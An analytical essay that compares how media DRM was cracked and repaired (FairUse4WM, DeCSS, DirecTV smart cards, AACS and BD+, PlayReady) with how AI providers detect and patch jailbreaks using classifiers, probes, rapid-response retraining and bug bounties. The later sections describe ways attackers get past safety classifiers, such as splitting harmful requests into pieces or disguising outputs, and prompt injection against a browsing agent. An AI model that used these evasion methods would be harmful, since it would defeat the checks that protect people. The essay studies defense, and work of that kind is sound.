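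BetaNews noticed that "Divine Tao" is an anagram of "viodentia", which suggests that Divine Tao was either the same person or an admirer. TechPowerUp thought the two were different people, because Divine Tao claimed to have no access to the program's source code (*Microsoft's Windows Media DRM Cracked Again*, 2007). If TechPowerUp was right, Microsoft would have gained little by finding viodentia, since another programmer could continue the work without viodentia's help.

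Later accounts say Microsoft responded with another IBX on September 6, 2007, though the evidence for the exact day is thin. Microsoft had certainly released it by November, when the tool displayed a message on updated PCs that it did not yet support the new version. If the September date is correct, this repair took almost eight weeks, compared with nine days for the first one. The evidence for the next two years is even weaker. New tools reportedly appeared in 2008 and in March 2009, each for particular versions of the IBX, and Microsoft is said to have given one new component an old version number to confuse them.

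By that time the contest mattered much less to the music business, because the shops were giving up DRM on the songs they sold.

### Why music shops dropped DRM

In August 2006 the analyst Mike McGuire said that no company would get music from the labels without DRM. The following May, EMI began selling unprotected songs through iTunes, and Amazon announced that its coming music store would sell songs as unprotected MP3 files. Josh Bernoff, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Redmond Channel Partner that he expected DRM on music to fade out within a couple of years, as the labels realized that selling without it did not hurt their sales. By early 2008 all four large labels were selling unprotected music through Amazon, and in January 2009 Apple announced that it would remove DRM from all the songs in the iTunes store.

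It is doubtful that the crackers had won. EMI started with iTunes, which used Apple's FairPlay rather than Microsoft's IBX, during the months when Microsoft's newest protection was apparently holding.

The labels also dropped DRM on purchased songs, where cracks had done the least damage. Buyers could already remove the protection by burning a song to a CD, as Jon Healey pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Fair and Unfair Uses* (2006). Healey argued that FairUse4WM therefore had little to do with fair use, and that its real effect was to let subscribers keep songs they had only rented, changing the terms of a deal they had accepted. Beale Screamer had made the same distinction in 2001, saying he would not have broken Microsoft's DRM if companies had used it only for previews and rentals. Subscription services, where a crack could do the most damage, kept their DRM after the shops had abandoned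 it. If cracking had been the main reason for dropping DRM, subscription services should have dropped it first.

A better explanation is that DRM on sold music protected very little and lost the labels customers. Jobs, Bernoff and Slater all argued that the same songs were available unprotected on CDs and file-sharing networks, so locking the downloaded copy hardly affected what people could get for nothing. DRM lost the labels customers because Apple did not let other companies' protected songs play on the iPod, the most popular music player of the time. Shops that used Microsoft's DRM therefore could not sell to iPod owners, so a label that wanted iTunes to have a serious competitor had to let other shops sell MP3 files, which the iPod could play.

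Cracking probably helped less directly, by making DRM burdensome to maintain. Every repair took engineers' time, and most required shops and customers to install something. The labels might have kept accepting that burden if DRM had been keeping their music off the internet, but it wasn't, so they had little reason to keep paying for repairs.

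## Renewable protection in pay television and on discs

Film studios and pay-television companies kept their protection after the record labels gave up DRM on songs, and it was cracked too. They differed from Microsoft in which part they could replace after a break and in how the replacement reached people who already owned the equipment.

### The DVD player that nobody could repair

Electronics makers introduced the DVD in 1996. Hollywood would not release its best films on it without copy protection, so the industry hurriedly added the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each player left the factory with every key it would ever need and one fixed set of rules, as Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues explained in *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (2003). They worked for Cryptography Research, a security company that had audited DVD players and was promoting its own design.

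CSS included a way to recover from a break. Each manufacturer had its own keys, and if one manufacturer's keys leaked, the studios were supposed to be able to press new DVDs that those keys would not open. But the cryptography was too weak for this to work. CSS keys were 40 bits long, which gives about a trillion possibilities. *Copyright and DRM* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security textbook, puts the effective length at 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, wrote the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS. The studios could not change the cipher without making every DVD player in the world obsolete, so the break was permanent. A break in an open-weight AI model's safeguards is similarly hard to repair once people have downloaded the model.

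Kocher and colleagues thought that revocation would probably have failed even with good cryptography, because a major manufacturer's customers would not have accepted players that could not play new films. Manufacturers also had little reason to make their players secure, since players sold better if buyers could turn off the regional restrictions, and a manufacturer lost nothing when someone broke its player's security. Cryptography Research eventually stopped auditing CSS players because manufacturers only wanted a document showing that theirs was not the "least secure" on the market.

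The break did not ruin the DVD. By 2008, according to Anderson, Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales.

### Cards that the broadcaster could replace

A satellite broadcaster sends the same scrambled signal to everyone, so it must control who can unscramble it. From the late 1980s, broadcasters split this job between two devices. The set-top box did the heavy processing needed to unscramble the picture. A smart card, a plastic card with a small computer inside, held the subscriber's secret keys and gave the box a new unscrambling key about every half second. If pirates extracted the secrets, the broadcaster could send out new cards without replacing the expensive boxes. Anderson compares Microsoft's IBX to these cards.

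New cards cost several dollars each when most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month, so broadcasters did not want to replace cards more than once a year. Pirates could copy a new card within months. By mid-1995, Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, most of them sold by mail order from Dublin.

Broadcasters therefore looked for repairs they could send over the air. One of the more effective was to broadcast small programs for the cards to run. A pirate's copy rarely imitated the real card perfectly. If a difference between them, even a small one in timing, changed the result of a calculation, the copy produced the wrong key and the picture stayed scrambled.

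The Eurocrypt system could also expel a single card. Each card held its own key and a key for every group it belonged to, which were its pair, its four, its eight, and so on, up to the whole audience. To expel a card, the broadcaster replaced all the group keys that the card knew. It sent each new key twice, once to each half of the group, except the pair's key, which it sent only to the other card. Ten million subscribers need 24 levels of groups, because 2^24 is about 17 million, so this takes 2 × 24 − 1 = 47 messages. At about ten messages a second, the broadcaster could finish in about five seconds. Sending a new key to each subscriber separately would have taken more than 11 days. But the broadcaster first had to find out which card the pirates had copied.

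The best-known repair of this kind was by DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster. Pirates had reprogrammed its H series smart cards, which came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999, to open every channel. According to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001), DirecTV first broadcast a program that searched the cards for altered code and damaged it. The pirates responded by making their cards read-only. DirecTV then sent a few bytes of data to every H card and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them, which forced the pirates to accept the data.

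DirecTV had done this 63 times by November 2000. The pirates realized that the pieces were forming a program that could disable their cards, but a card without the pieces no longer worked. On Sunday, January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent the command to run the program. It wrote an endless loop into a write-once part of the card's memory, which permanently disabled the card.

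Estimates of the damage vary. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* puts the loss at 100,000 cards and 98% of the pirates' access. Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* gives more than 200,000 viewers, most of them in Canada, where the cards were legal. These can only be rough guesses, because there was no register of pirate viewers. In Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*, a DirecTV spokesman called the operation "by far our most successful effort". Another spokesman, Robert Mercer, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that such countermeasures were "a short-term solution".

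Mercer was right. The attack did not affect pirates who used a PC to imitate a card, and hacked versions of DirecTV's next card were already on sale. Later that year, according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*, dozens of websites were selling ways around the January attack.

Pirates had been using hacked H cards for about four years, so DirecTV was far slower than Microsoft, which took nine days over its first patch against FairUse4WM. But DirecTV, unlike Microsoft, could make the pirates' existing equipment useless without asking them to install anything. This was expensive for the pirates' customers. The US Department of Justice reported that undercover customs agents had sold 3,577 pirate cards for more than $516,000, and that DirecTV shut down the cards sold through the government's website on July 2 and 6, 1999. Someone who has lost a card worth several hundred dollars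 may hesitate to buy another. FairUse4WM, by contrast, was free, and its users kept the songs they had unlocked.

Smart cards eventually became much harder to copy. Their makers built secret encryption methods into the chip, so a pirate had to trace thousands of microscopic components instead of reading out a program. Anderson writes that only a handful of laboratories could do this. The industry hired many of them as consultants and took the main commercial pirates to court, so the chips were not the only reason piracy became harder.

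### New discs without the old keys

High-definition films came out in 2006 on two competing disc formats, HD DVD and Blu-ray, which both used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Schneier (2007), in *More AACS Cracking*, wrote that the designers of both formats had expected cracks and planned how to restore protection for later films.

AACS gives each player its own set of keys, arranged in groups much as in Eurocrypt. Each disc carries a block of data that a player with valid keys can use to calculate the film's key. If a player's keys leak, the AACS licensing authority prepares a new block that does not work with those keys, and factories press it onto later discs. Other players work as before. Nobody can change the discs already sold, so the leaked keys will always open them.

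People began unlocking individual discs in December 2006, and the first player keys appeared on the internet in February 2007. The keys came from a program for playing discs on a PC, and blacklisting them at once would have stopped honest customers from playing new films with it. So the authority first had the program's maker issue a free update with new keys. Ed Felten of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) explained in CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) why the update took months. The authority could issue new keys quickly, but attackers could find them by repeating their earlier analysis unless the programmers also restructured the software. The authority had also promised manufacturers 90 days' notice before it blacklisted their keys.

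The repair took three months, and the first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in the shops on May 22, 2007. Five days earlier, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that could copy them. According to CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted the others. SlySoft therefore did not have to break the rewritten software, which Felten had guessed would take attackers about three weeks. On May 23, someone posted a key for the new discs in a comment on a blog.

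An attacker can repeat this trick. If each round of blacklisting takes 90 days, four keys in reserve are enough for about a year. CITP thought the authority might shorten the notice period, but that making and shipping discs would still take at least several weeks. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, in *Pirate Evolution*, showed that an attacker may not need a new player for every round. A player holds keys for many groups of different sizes. The attacker can use a large group's key first, then switch to a smaller group's key when the authority splits the large group to narrow down the suspects.

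The authority also has to know which player leaked. The security consultancy ISE (2005) warned before the discs came out that AACS's tracing method did not meet this need. CITP expected the authority to identify SlySoft's key by examining its program, but a pirate who releases only copied films gives the authority much less to examine.

Dates collected from user forums suggest that the next rounds went little better. SlySoft beat a new block in April 2008 within about five days, and another that August on the day it appeared. Blocks from that September and October lasted about six months before anyone published a way to open them. But SlySoft had good reason to keep its keys secret, so its customers may have been copying the discs much sooner.

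### Security code on the disc

Kocher and colleagues had proposed a different kind of repair in 2003. In their design, called self-protecting digital content, each disc carries its own security program and the player only supplies a simple environment to run it in. The program checks the player's model, its software version and the equipment connected to it before deciding whether to decode the film. It might allow only a lower resolution on a player with weak security. After a crack, the studio can write a new program for its next film without changing any players. This program can respond to flaws that nobody thought of when the players went on sale, whereas AACS can only exclude keys. The design also puts the company that loses money from copying, the studio, in charge of the repair.

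The program can also mark the picture. The disc holds two slightly different versions of some frames, and the program chooses between them according to the player. The sequence of versions in a pirate copy identifies the player used to make it.

Pirates could try to hide which players they used by mixing the output of several. Kocher and colleagues calculated what would happen if pirates used four players out of a billion. There are at most (10^9)^4, or 10^36, possible groups of four. If each player gets one of a frame's two versions at random, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four players in an innocent group got the version missing from the copy, which clears that group. If 1% of the 162,000 frames in a 90-minute film have two versions, the chance that none of these 1,620 frames clears a given innocent group is (15/16)^1620, or about 4 × 10^−46. Across 10^36 groups, the expected number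 of innocent groups still under suspicion is about 4 × 10^−10. The studio would almost certainly identify the right four players and could block them from its later films, though the pirates could buy four more.

The engineers admitted that older discs would keep their older security, and that no player could stop people from recording the screen or sharing an already unprotected copy.

Cryptography Research worked with Twentieth Century Fox, Sony and Panasonic to turn the idea into BD+, which Blu-ray discs could use on top of AACS. An attacker can try to defeat BD+ by building an imitation player on a PC that gives the disc's program the same answers a real player would. SlySoft could copy BD+ discs by March 2008, about half a year after the first ones came out. When studios changed the program later that year, SlySoft reportedly needed several weeks to catch up. AACS updates had usually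 delayed attackers for less time, but several weeks is short compared with the years over which a studio makes much of its money from a film, and the films SlySoft had already cracked could still be copied.

### Why some repairs lasted longer

| System | What the owner can replace | How the repair arrives | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | Nothing, in practice | It doesn't | Every DVD |
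| Pay-television card | The card or the code on it | By post or in the broadcast | Programs already recorded |
| Windows Media DRM | The IBX | By download, if the customer agrees | Songs already unlocked |
| AACS | The set of keys that new discs accept | On new discs, with updates for some players | Older discs |
| BD+ | The security program | On new discs | Older discs |

Pay television ended up with the strongest protection of the five, after years of losing to pirates. Its main advantage was that a pirate card was useless without the broadcaster's live signal, which could also carry countermeasures. A disc works without further contact with the studio, so a studio can repair the protection only on films it has yet to sell.

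The subscription helped because viewers were paying mostly for upcoming programs. Someone whose pirate card stopped working on January 21 could not watch the Super Bowl, and old recordings were no substitute. Windows Media subscriptions gave shops some of the same control, but the songs a subscriber had unlocked would be worth just as much the following year.

The hardware's contribution is harder to judge. The first AACS keys came from PC software, whose memory the PC's owner can inspect, and pirates had more trouble with later smart cards than with early ones. But DirecTV's H card and DVD players were also hardware. A chip that is hard to read delays a break, but the system still needs a way to deliver the repair afterwards.

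### PlayReady

Microsoft released PlayReady, the successor to Windows Media DRM, in 2008. It runs on televisions and set-top boxes as well as PCs, and companies still use it. In July 2026 the AI music service Udio chose a package that combines PlayReady with Google's Widevine and Apple's FairPlay, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

PlayReady has most of the advantages of pay television because its main users are streaming services, which have a live connection to the customer and usually a subscription. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the company may upgrade PlayReady in response to threats, and content owners can refuse to supply devices that have not updated recently. Each device also has a digital certificate that identifies it to the license server. Microsoft issues these certificates and can revoke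 them, according to its *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority*. The SL2000 security level covers protection that relies mostly on software, while the higher SL3000 level requires secure hardware and protects the best-quality films.

The software version has a poor recent record. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* (2024) describes how researchers at a commercial security laboratory recovered content keys on Windows 10 and 11 from several large streaming services. They gave Microsoft their full research in November 2024. The weakness was in all 22 versions of Windows 10 they list, from August 2022 to October 2025, when Microsoft ended normal support. The laboratory was in a dispute with Microsoft over payment and had an interest in making the flaws look serious. Amazon, whose service was affected, said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the technique against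 it.

Microsoft was also slow to revoke a certificate, although it had the means to do so quickly. In 2022 the laboratory told the company about a compromised certificate for set-top boxes of the French broadcaster Canal+, but the certificate was not revoked until August 2024. According to Security Explorations, the researchers then had their demonstration working again in less than an hour, because the license server also accepted certificates made for Windows PCs.

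Secure hardware did not stop someone from leaking PlayReady certificates of both levels in the summer of 2025. TorrentFreak, a piracy news site, reported that Microsoft had asked GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns, to remove the SL3000 certificates. The request confirmed that they were real. According to Red Hot Cyber, nobody knew where the leak had come from. A takedown notice does not stop anyone who already has a copy, so Microsoft would have to revoke the certificates. If honest customers' televisions use the same certificates, those customers would lose their 4K films too. Kocher and colleagues thought DVD buyers would never have tolerated that kind of revocation.

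## How an AI provider updates its safety layers

Companies that offer AI models over the internet usually run both the model and its safeguards on their own servers, so a new version of a safeguard applies to every customer's next request. Microsoft had to persuade customers to install a new IBX, and film studios had to press new discs. Only pay television could update its protection almost as easily as an AI provider can. The provider still has to make the repair, and how long that takes depends on which layer has failed.

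### Which layers can change quickly

Account bans and access rules are the quickest to change, because the provider only has to edit its own records. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a hidden limit on using the model for AI research. It reversed that policy within about a day, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). On June 12, the US government restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended both for everyone at once, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

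Banning a user stops only that person, who may be able to open another account, and the jailbreak still works for everyone else. Suspending the model, as Sky suspended its films in 2006, stops the jailbreak but also stops all honest use.

A provider can also make an existing classifier stricter. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin. Anthropic said that it can adjust the size of the margin, and that it made Fable 5's larger than those of earlier models. In principle, adjusting the margin can be as simple as changing the classifier's threshold.

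Replacing the classifier takes longer. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days to deal with a jailbreak.

Refusal training is harder to change because it is part of the model. Retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can alter how it handles others, so the provider has to test the whole model again before releasing it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repair of this sort, which OpenAI made in December 2025 to ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email for the agent to follow. OpenAI had trained another language model to invent such attacks, try them on a simulated agent and improve them. When the attacking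 model found a new class of attacks that worked, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model to ignore them and gave it to all Atlas users. OpenAI did not say how long this took. A slow repair would also have been less dangerous than after a public jailbreak, because OpenAI's own system had found the attacks.

| What the provider changes | What this involves | Published evidence of speed |
|---|---|---|
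| Account or access rule | Editing its own records | At once, or within about a day |
| Classifier threshold | Changing a setting and checking the false positives | None |
| Classifier | Training, testing and deploying a new one | Often 1 to 10 days, according to Anthropic |
| Refusal training | Retraining and retesting the model | OpenAI has done it but gave no duration |
| Design of the safeguards | Inventing and building a new defense | Weeks to months, according to Anthropic |

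The classifier is therefore an AI provider's closest equivalent to the IBX. It is separate from the expensive part of the system, and the provider can replace it in days without changing the rest.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic designed its classifiers to be replaceable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English for which subjects the model may and may not discuss. In the paper's chemical weapons example, permitted subjects include explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals.

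A language model without refusal training then writes requests on every subject in both lists, along with answers to them. Other software translates and rewords these examples and disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the training data includes the same content in many forms. Anthropic trains the classifier on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger, its staff add a rule and run the process again, without having to wait for real users to supply thousands of harmful examples.

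The 2025 system had two classifiers. The first checked the customer's request, and the second checked the model's answer as the model wrote it. The second one was harder to train, because it had to judge an unfinished answer. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and if the estimate passed a threshold, the answer stopped there. For an answer of T tokens, training minimized

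L = λ·L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens. L_BCE is the standard penalty for assigning a poor probability to a yes-or-no question. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets how much it counts.

An early version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the improved system refused about 19 more than the model did alone, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for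 the model alone.

The 0.38% figure is for a system whose rules covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Adding rules is easy, but each new subject brings borderline requests, some of which the classifier will misjudge.

### Finding out about a jailbreak

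A provider cannot repair a break it does not know about. Viodentia posted FairUse4WM on a public forum, where Microsoft could find it, but someone who wants an AI model's help with a weapon has good reason to keep a jailbreak private.

Anthropic pays people to report jailbreaks. In May 2025 it offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past its weapons classifiers, paying more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and drew out better answers. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person might need 50 hours to find a good one, which makes the top payment worth $520 an hour. A bounty works only if it is more attractive than the alternatives, such as selling the jailbreak elsewhere, so the company also said it would watch for such sales and might raise its payments.

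Anthropic looks for unreported jailbreaks in two other ways. Outside companies search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access credentials, especially those of vetted customers whom Anthropic exempts from its classifiers. Anthropic also monitors conversations offline, using more powerful classifiers to examine them afterwards. These can be slower and more thorough than the classifiers that run during a conversation because no customer is waiting. They cannot stop the first harmful answer, but they may reveal the technique before many people have used it. Anthropic tests them on conversations with bounty hunters, who it knows are attempting jailbreaks.

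Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed such bounty programs but warned that sorting the reports can take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised companies to define in advance what counts as a successful bypass, address known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. A jailbreak is harder to reproduce than a software bug because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. The agencies also asked how companies should handle jailbreaks that work on several firms' models, and how anyone can judge a jailbreak's severity without knowing how customers are using the model.

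Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could get it. Staff can raise the resulting level but cannot lower it. One reason to raise it is that no quick repair exists, so the scale takes the likely exposure window into account. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

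### Learning from one example

Once the provider has a working jailbreak, a useful repair has to stop variations of it that attackers have not written yet. Blocking only that exact prompt would achieve very little, because an attacker could change a few words.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this and gave the approach its name. Defenses meant to be permanent had a poor record, and people had publicly broken some of them within hours of release. The researchers therefore studied how much a defender could learn from a handful of successful attacks, rather than trying to build a defense that would never fail.

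Their main technique was to generate variants of each jailbreak. They gave a language model one example and asked it to identify the strategy, then write new prompts that used the same strategy for other harmful requests. By repeating this, they produced up to 1,000 variants per jailbreak to train on.

They tested the idea on six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each protected by a classifier that checked the user's prompt. They compared five ways of using the variants:

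- retraining the classifier on them
- writing text patterns that matched them
- training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the existing classifier the five most similar examples each time it judged a prompt
- adding protective text to the user's prompt

Retraining the classifier worked best. With a single example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks using those strategies by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of modified versions, such as ones that used a different code to disguise the request, by 93.6%. Text patterns did almost as well on the original strategies but noticeably worse on the modified ones. Much of the benefit of retraining came from the variants. When the researchers trained the classifier repeatedly on the same few examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the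 variants.

After retraining, the classifier blocked only slightly more harmless prompts. However, the researchers had trained it on harmless prompts from the same collection they used for this test, so the increase would probably be larger on unfamiliar traffic.

A more important limitation is that Peng and colleagues chose the modified attacks in advance. Nobody studied the repaired classifier to find a way around it, the way viodentia did with Microsoft's patches. The researchers acknowledged that attackers who knew how the repairs worked might design jailbreaks to exploit them.

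They also say that rapid response would be worth relying on only if the provider discovers jailbreaks soon and deploys repairs quickly, and if a single failure does not do too much damage. A repair after three days can still prevent most of the harm if an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but it comes too late if the attacker needs only one answer.

### A repair in under three hours

Anthropic tested the method on its own classifiers and reported the results in May 2025. It split about 16,000 prompts from the people who had attacked the first Constitutional Classifiers into an earlier half and a later half. It generated variants of the earlier attacks, trained a new classifier on them, and tested it on the later attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

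Splitting the prompts by date makes this a better test than a random split, because a real repair also has to use past attacks to stop future ones. But the later attacks were aimed at the old classifier and came from the same people working on the same questions. Some were probably refinements of earlier attacks. The result is good evidence that a repair can end a campaign already under way, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker with a new approach.

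Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another 1 to 2 hours. Deploying it could take days, which is why Anthropic allows up to 10 days for a repair even though training and testing take less than three hours. Faster training would hardly shorten the exposure window, since most of that time is spent confirming the report, deciding what to do and deploying the new classifier. Microsoft's first patch against FairUse4WM took nine days, which would fall within Anthropic's range.

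On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the repair also raised the share of harmless questions that the classifier blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could correct this by generating more examples of harmless advanced biology. Few customers ask about advanced biology, so an average over all traffic doesn't show how often these questions are blocked. For the biologists who do ask, each hurried repair could make the model a little less useful unless somebody goes back to fix the false positives.

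### Guardrails that update themselves

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has automated most of this process. It sells a guardrail, a small language model that screens requests to other companies' AI systems and the answers they give. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has updated the guardrail since April 2026.

The system deals with two kinds of failure. The first is a new jailbreak technique, which disguises a familiar kind of harmful request. Sangfor's security staff collect these from customers, research papers and online forums, and supply at least 30 examples of each. The second is a new category of harm, such as help with illegal gambling, where the wording is perfectly ordinary but nobody has trained the guardrail on the subject. To find these, the system converts each conversation x into a list of numbers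 that represents its meaning and calculates a novelty score:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(x, x′)), summed over the 10 most similar training examples x′

The cosine is close to 1 when two conversations have similar meanings, so a high score means that the guardrail's training examples include nothing much like this conversation. The system sets aside conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. When at least 30 of them form a group, it alerts staff, who decide whether the group represents a real threat.

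After a threat is confirmed, three AI agents handle most of the guardrail update. The first writes about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless ones closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the guardrail cannot succeed by blocking the whole subject. The second agent checks the examples and has the current guardrail classify each one eight times. It keeps every example on which the guardrail was wrong or uncertain, and only some of the easy ones.

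Ming and colleagues found this selection useful because the guardrail's mistakes on a new threat tended to be of one kind, either missing harmful requests or blocking harmless ones. Before the updates, it caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. With role-play, where the user asks the model to act a part, it blocked 67% of harmless requests. After the updates, it caught about 98% or more of the harmful requests in both cases and blocked less than 2% of the harmless ones.

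The third agent trains a new guardrail from scratch on all the examples kept so far, including those for earlier threats, and grades it with an F1 score, which is out of 100 and falls when the guardrail misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. If the new guardrail scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one, it goes into service. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the process starts again with new examples. Anything in between gets another round of training. Over six updates, the guardrail kept nearly all of what it had learned from each one, and its scores on general safety tests hardly changed.

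An update took 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The other was a jailbreak in a language for which the agents could not write good examples, and the staff took over after the system failed twice.

These times start when someone confirms the threat, so they exclude the time it went unnoticed. They also exclude Sangfor's review before release, which Ming and colleagues name as one of the factors that now determine the overall speed. Still, the system is in daily commercial use and handled about seven threats a month, compared with the three or four that staff had managed.

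The threats were also milder than those Anthropic's weapons classifiers are meant to stop. If a guardrail lets through some gambling advice for a few days, the damage is limited, so Sangfor's product fits fairly well with the conditions Peng and colleagues set for rapid response. The same speed might be too slow for a system that protected against biological weapons.

Sangfor deliberately kept the human confirmation step because attackers write some of the traffic that the system learns from. Without this check, they could try to corrupt what it learns.

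A provider can update a guardrail even faster by not retraining anything. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guardrail that checks each prompt against a collection of known jailbreaks and descriptions of jailbreak strategies. If a harmful prompt gets past this check but a second check catches the model's answer, the system adds the prompt to the collection. When the collection started empty, the guardrail's detection rate on prompts rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks.

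It has several drawbacks. Checking both the prompt and the answer took about 10 seconds, a long wait for a chatbot. The system blocked 1.6% of harmless test prompts. It worked best on jailbreaks that reuse a fixed template and less well on jailbreaks that an attacker's AI rewrites for every attempt, because those have less in common with each other. It also cannot learn from a jailbreak that gets past both checks, because it learns only from attacks that the second check catches.

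### When more training is not enough

Some breaks come from ordinary software bugs rather than from what the classifier has learned. During Anthropic's first large test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through before each answer stopped.

Other breaks exploit the design itself, and these take weeks or months to repair. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds that defeated Anthropic's first design. In one, attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that the model put back together. In the other, they got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that it looked harmful only to someone who had also read the request. The first design used one classifier that checked only the request and another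 that checked only the answer. More training examples could not fully solve the problem, because the answer classifier lacked the request it needed to recognize the harm.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that examined the answer together with the request. In tests, this more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run. The rest of the redesign was largely meant to reduce that cost.

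The first saving in compute came from using two classifiers in sequence. A lightweight classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a better one. The lightweight classifier could not refuse anything by itself, so it could flag traffic on weak evidence.

The second saving came from a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal calculations to estimate whether a conversation is harmful. The model already does these calculations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

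To make the probe accurate, they had to deal with a weakness in the usual way of training on unfinished answers. Two answers may begin with the same harmless sentences and only later diverge, one of them becoming harmful. The standard penalty pushes the probe to call that shared opening 50% likely to be harmful, although there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the penalty at each token t a weight of

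w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_k/τ), summed over all the tokens k

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, higher if it suspects harm, and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. A token that looks harmless gets very little weight, so the probe can call the opening harmless without much penalty. A harmless answer that the probe is confident is harmful gets a heavy one, which discourages false positives.

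In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The decision then depends on both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

| System | Cost compared with the previous generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (two separate classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
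| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, which was the most expensive of the four. It is about 29 times cheaper than the previous generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the version published in 2025.

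The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38% and calls it an 87% drop. But the previous-generation system in the table refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of that drop came before the redesign. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it. Anthropic measured the 0.05% by running the system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 500 of them.

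The lower computing overhead may matter more for future repairs than the refusal rate does. After a break, a provider that uses 1% of its computing for classifiers can add another, even an inefficient one, and improve it later, while a provider already using 24% has much less room to do so.

Anthropic published the first design in January 2025 and tried the final version of its replacement on real traffic in December. Microsoft's experience suggests that a redesign can be worth a long wait, since its quick patches held for days and the new key storage in Windows Media Player 11 seems to have held for months. Until a redesign is ready, an AI provider can only widen its safety margin, run more expensive classifiers or restrict access, and much of the burden falls on honest customers.

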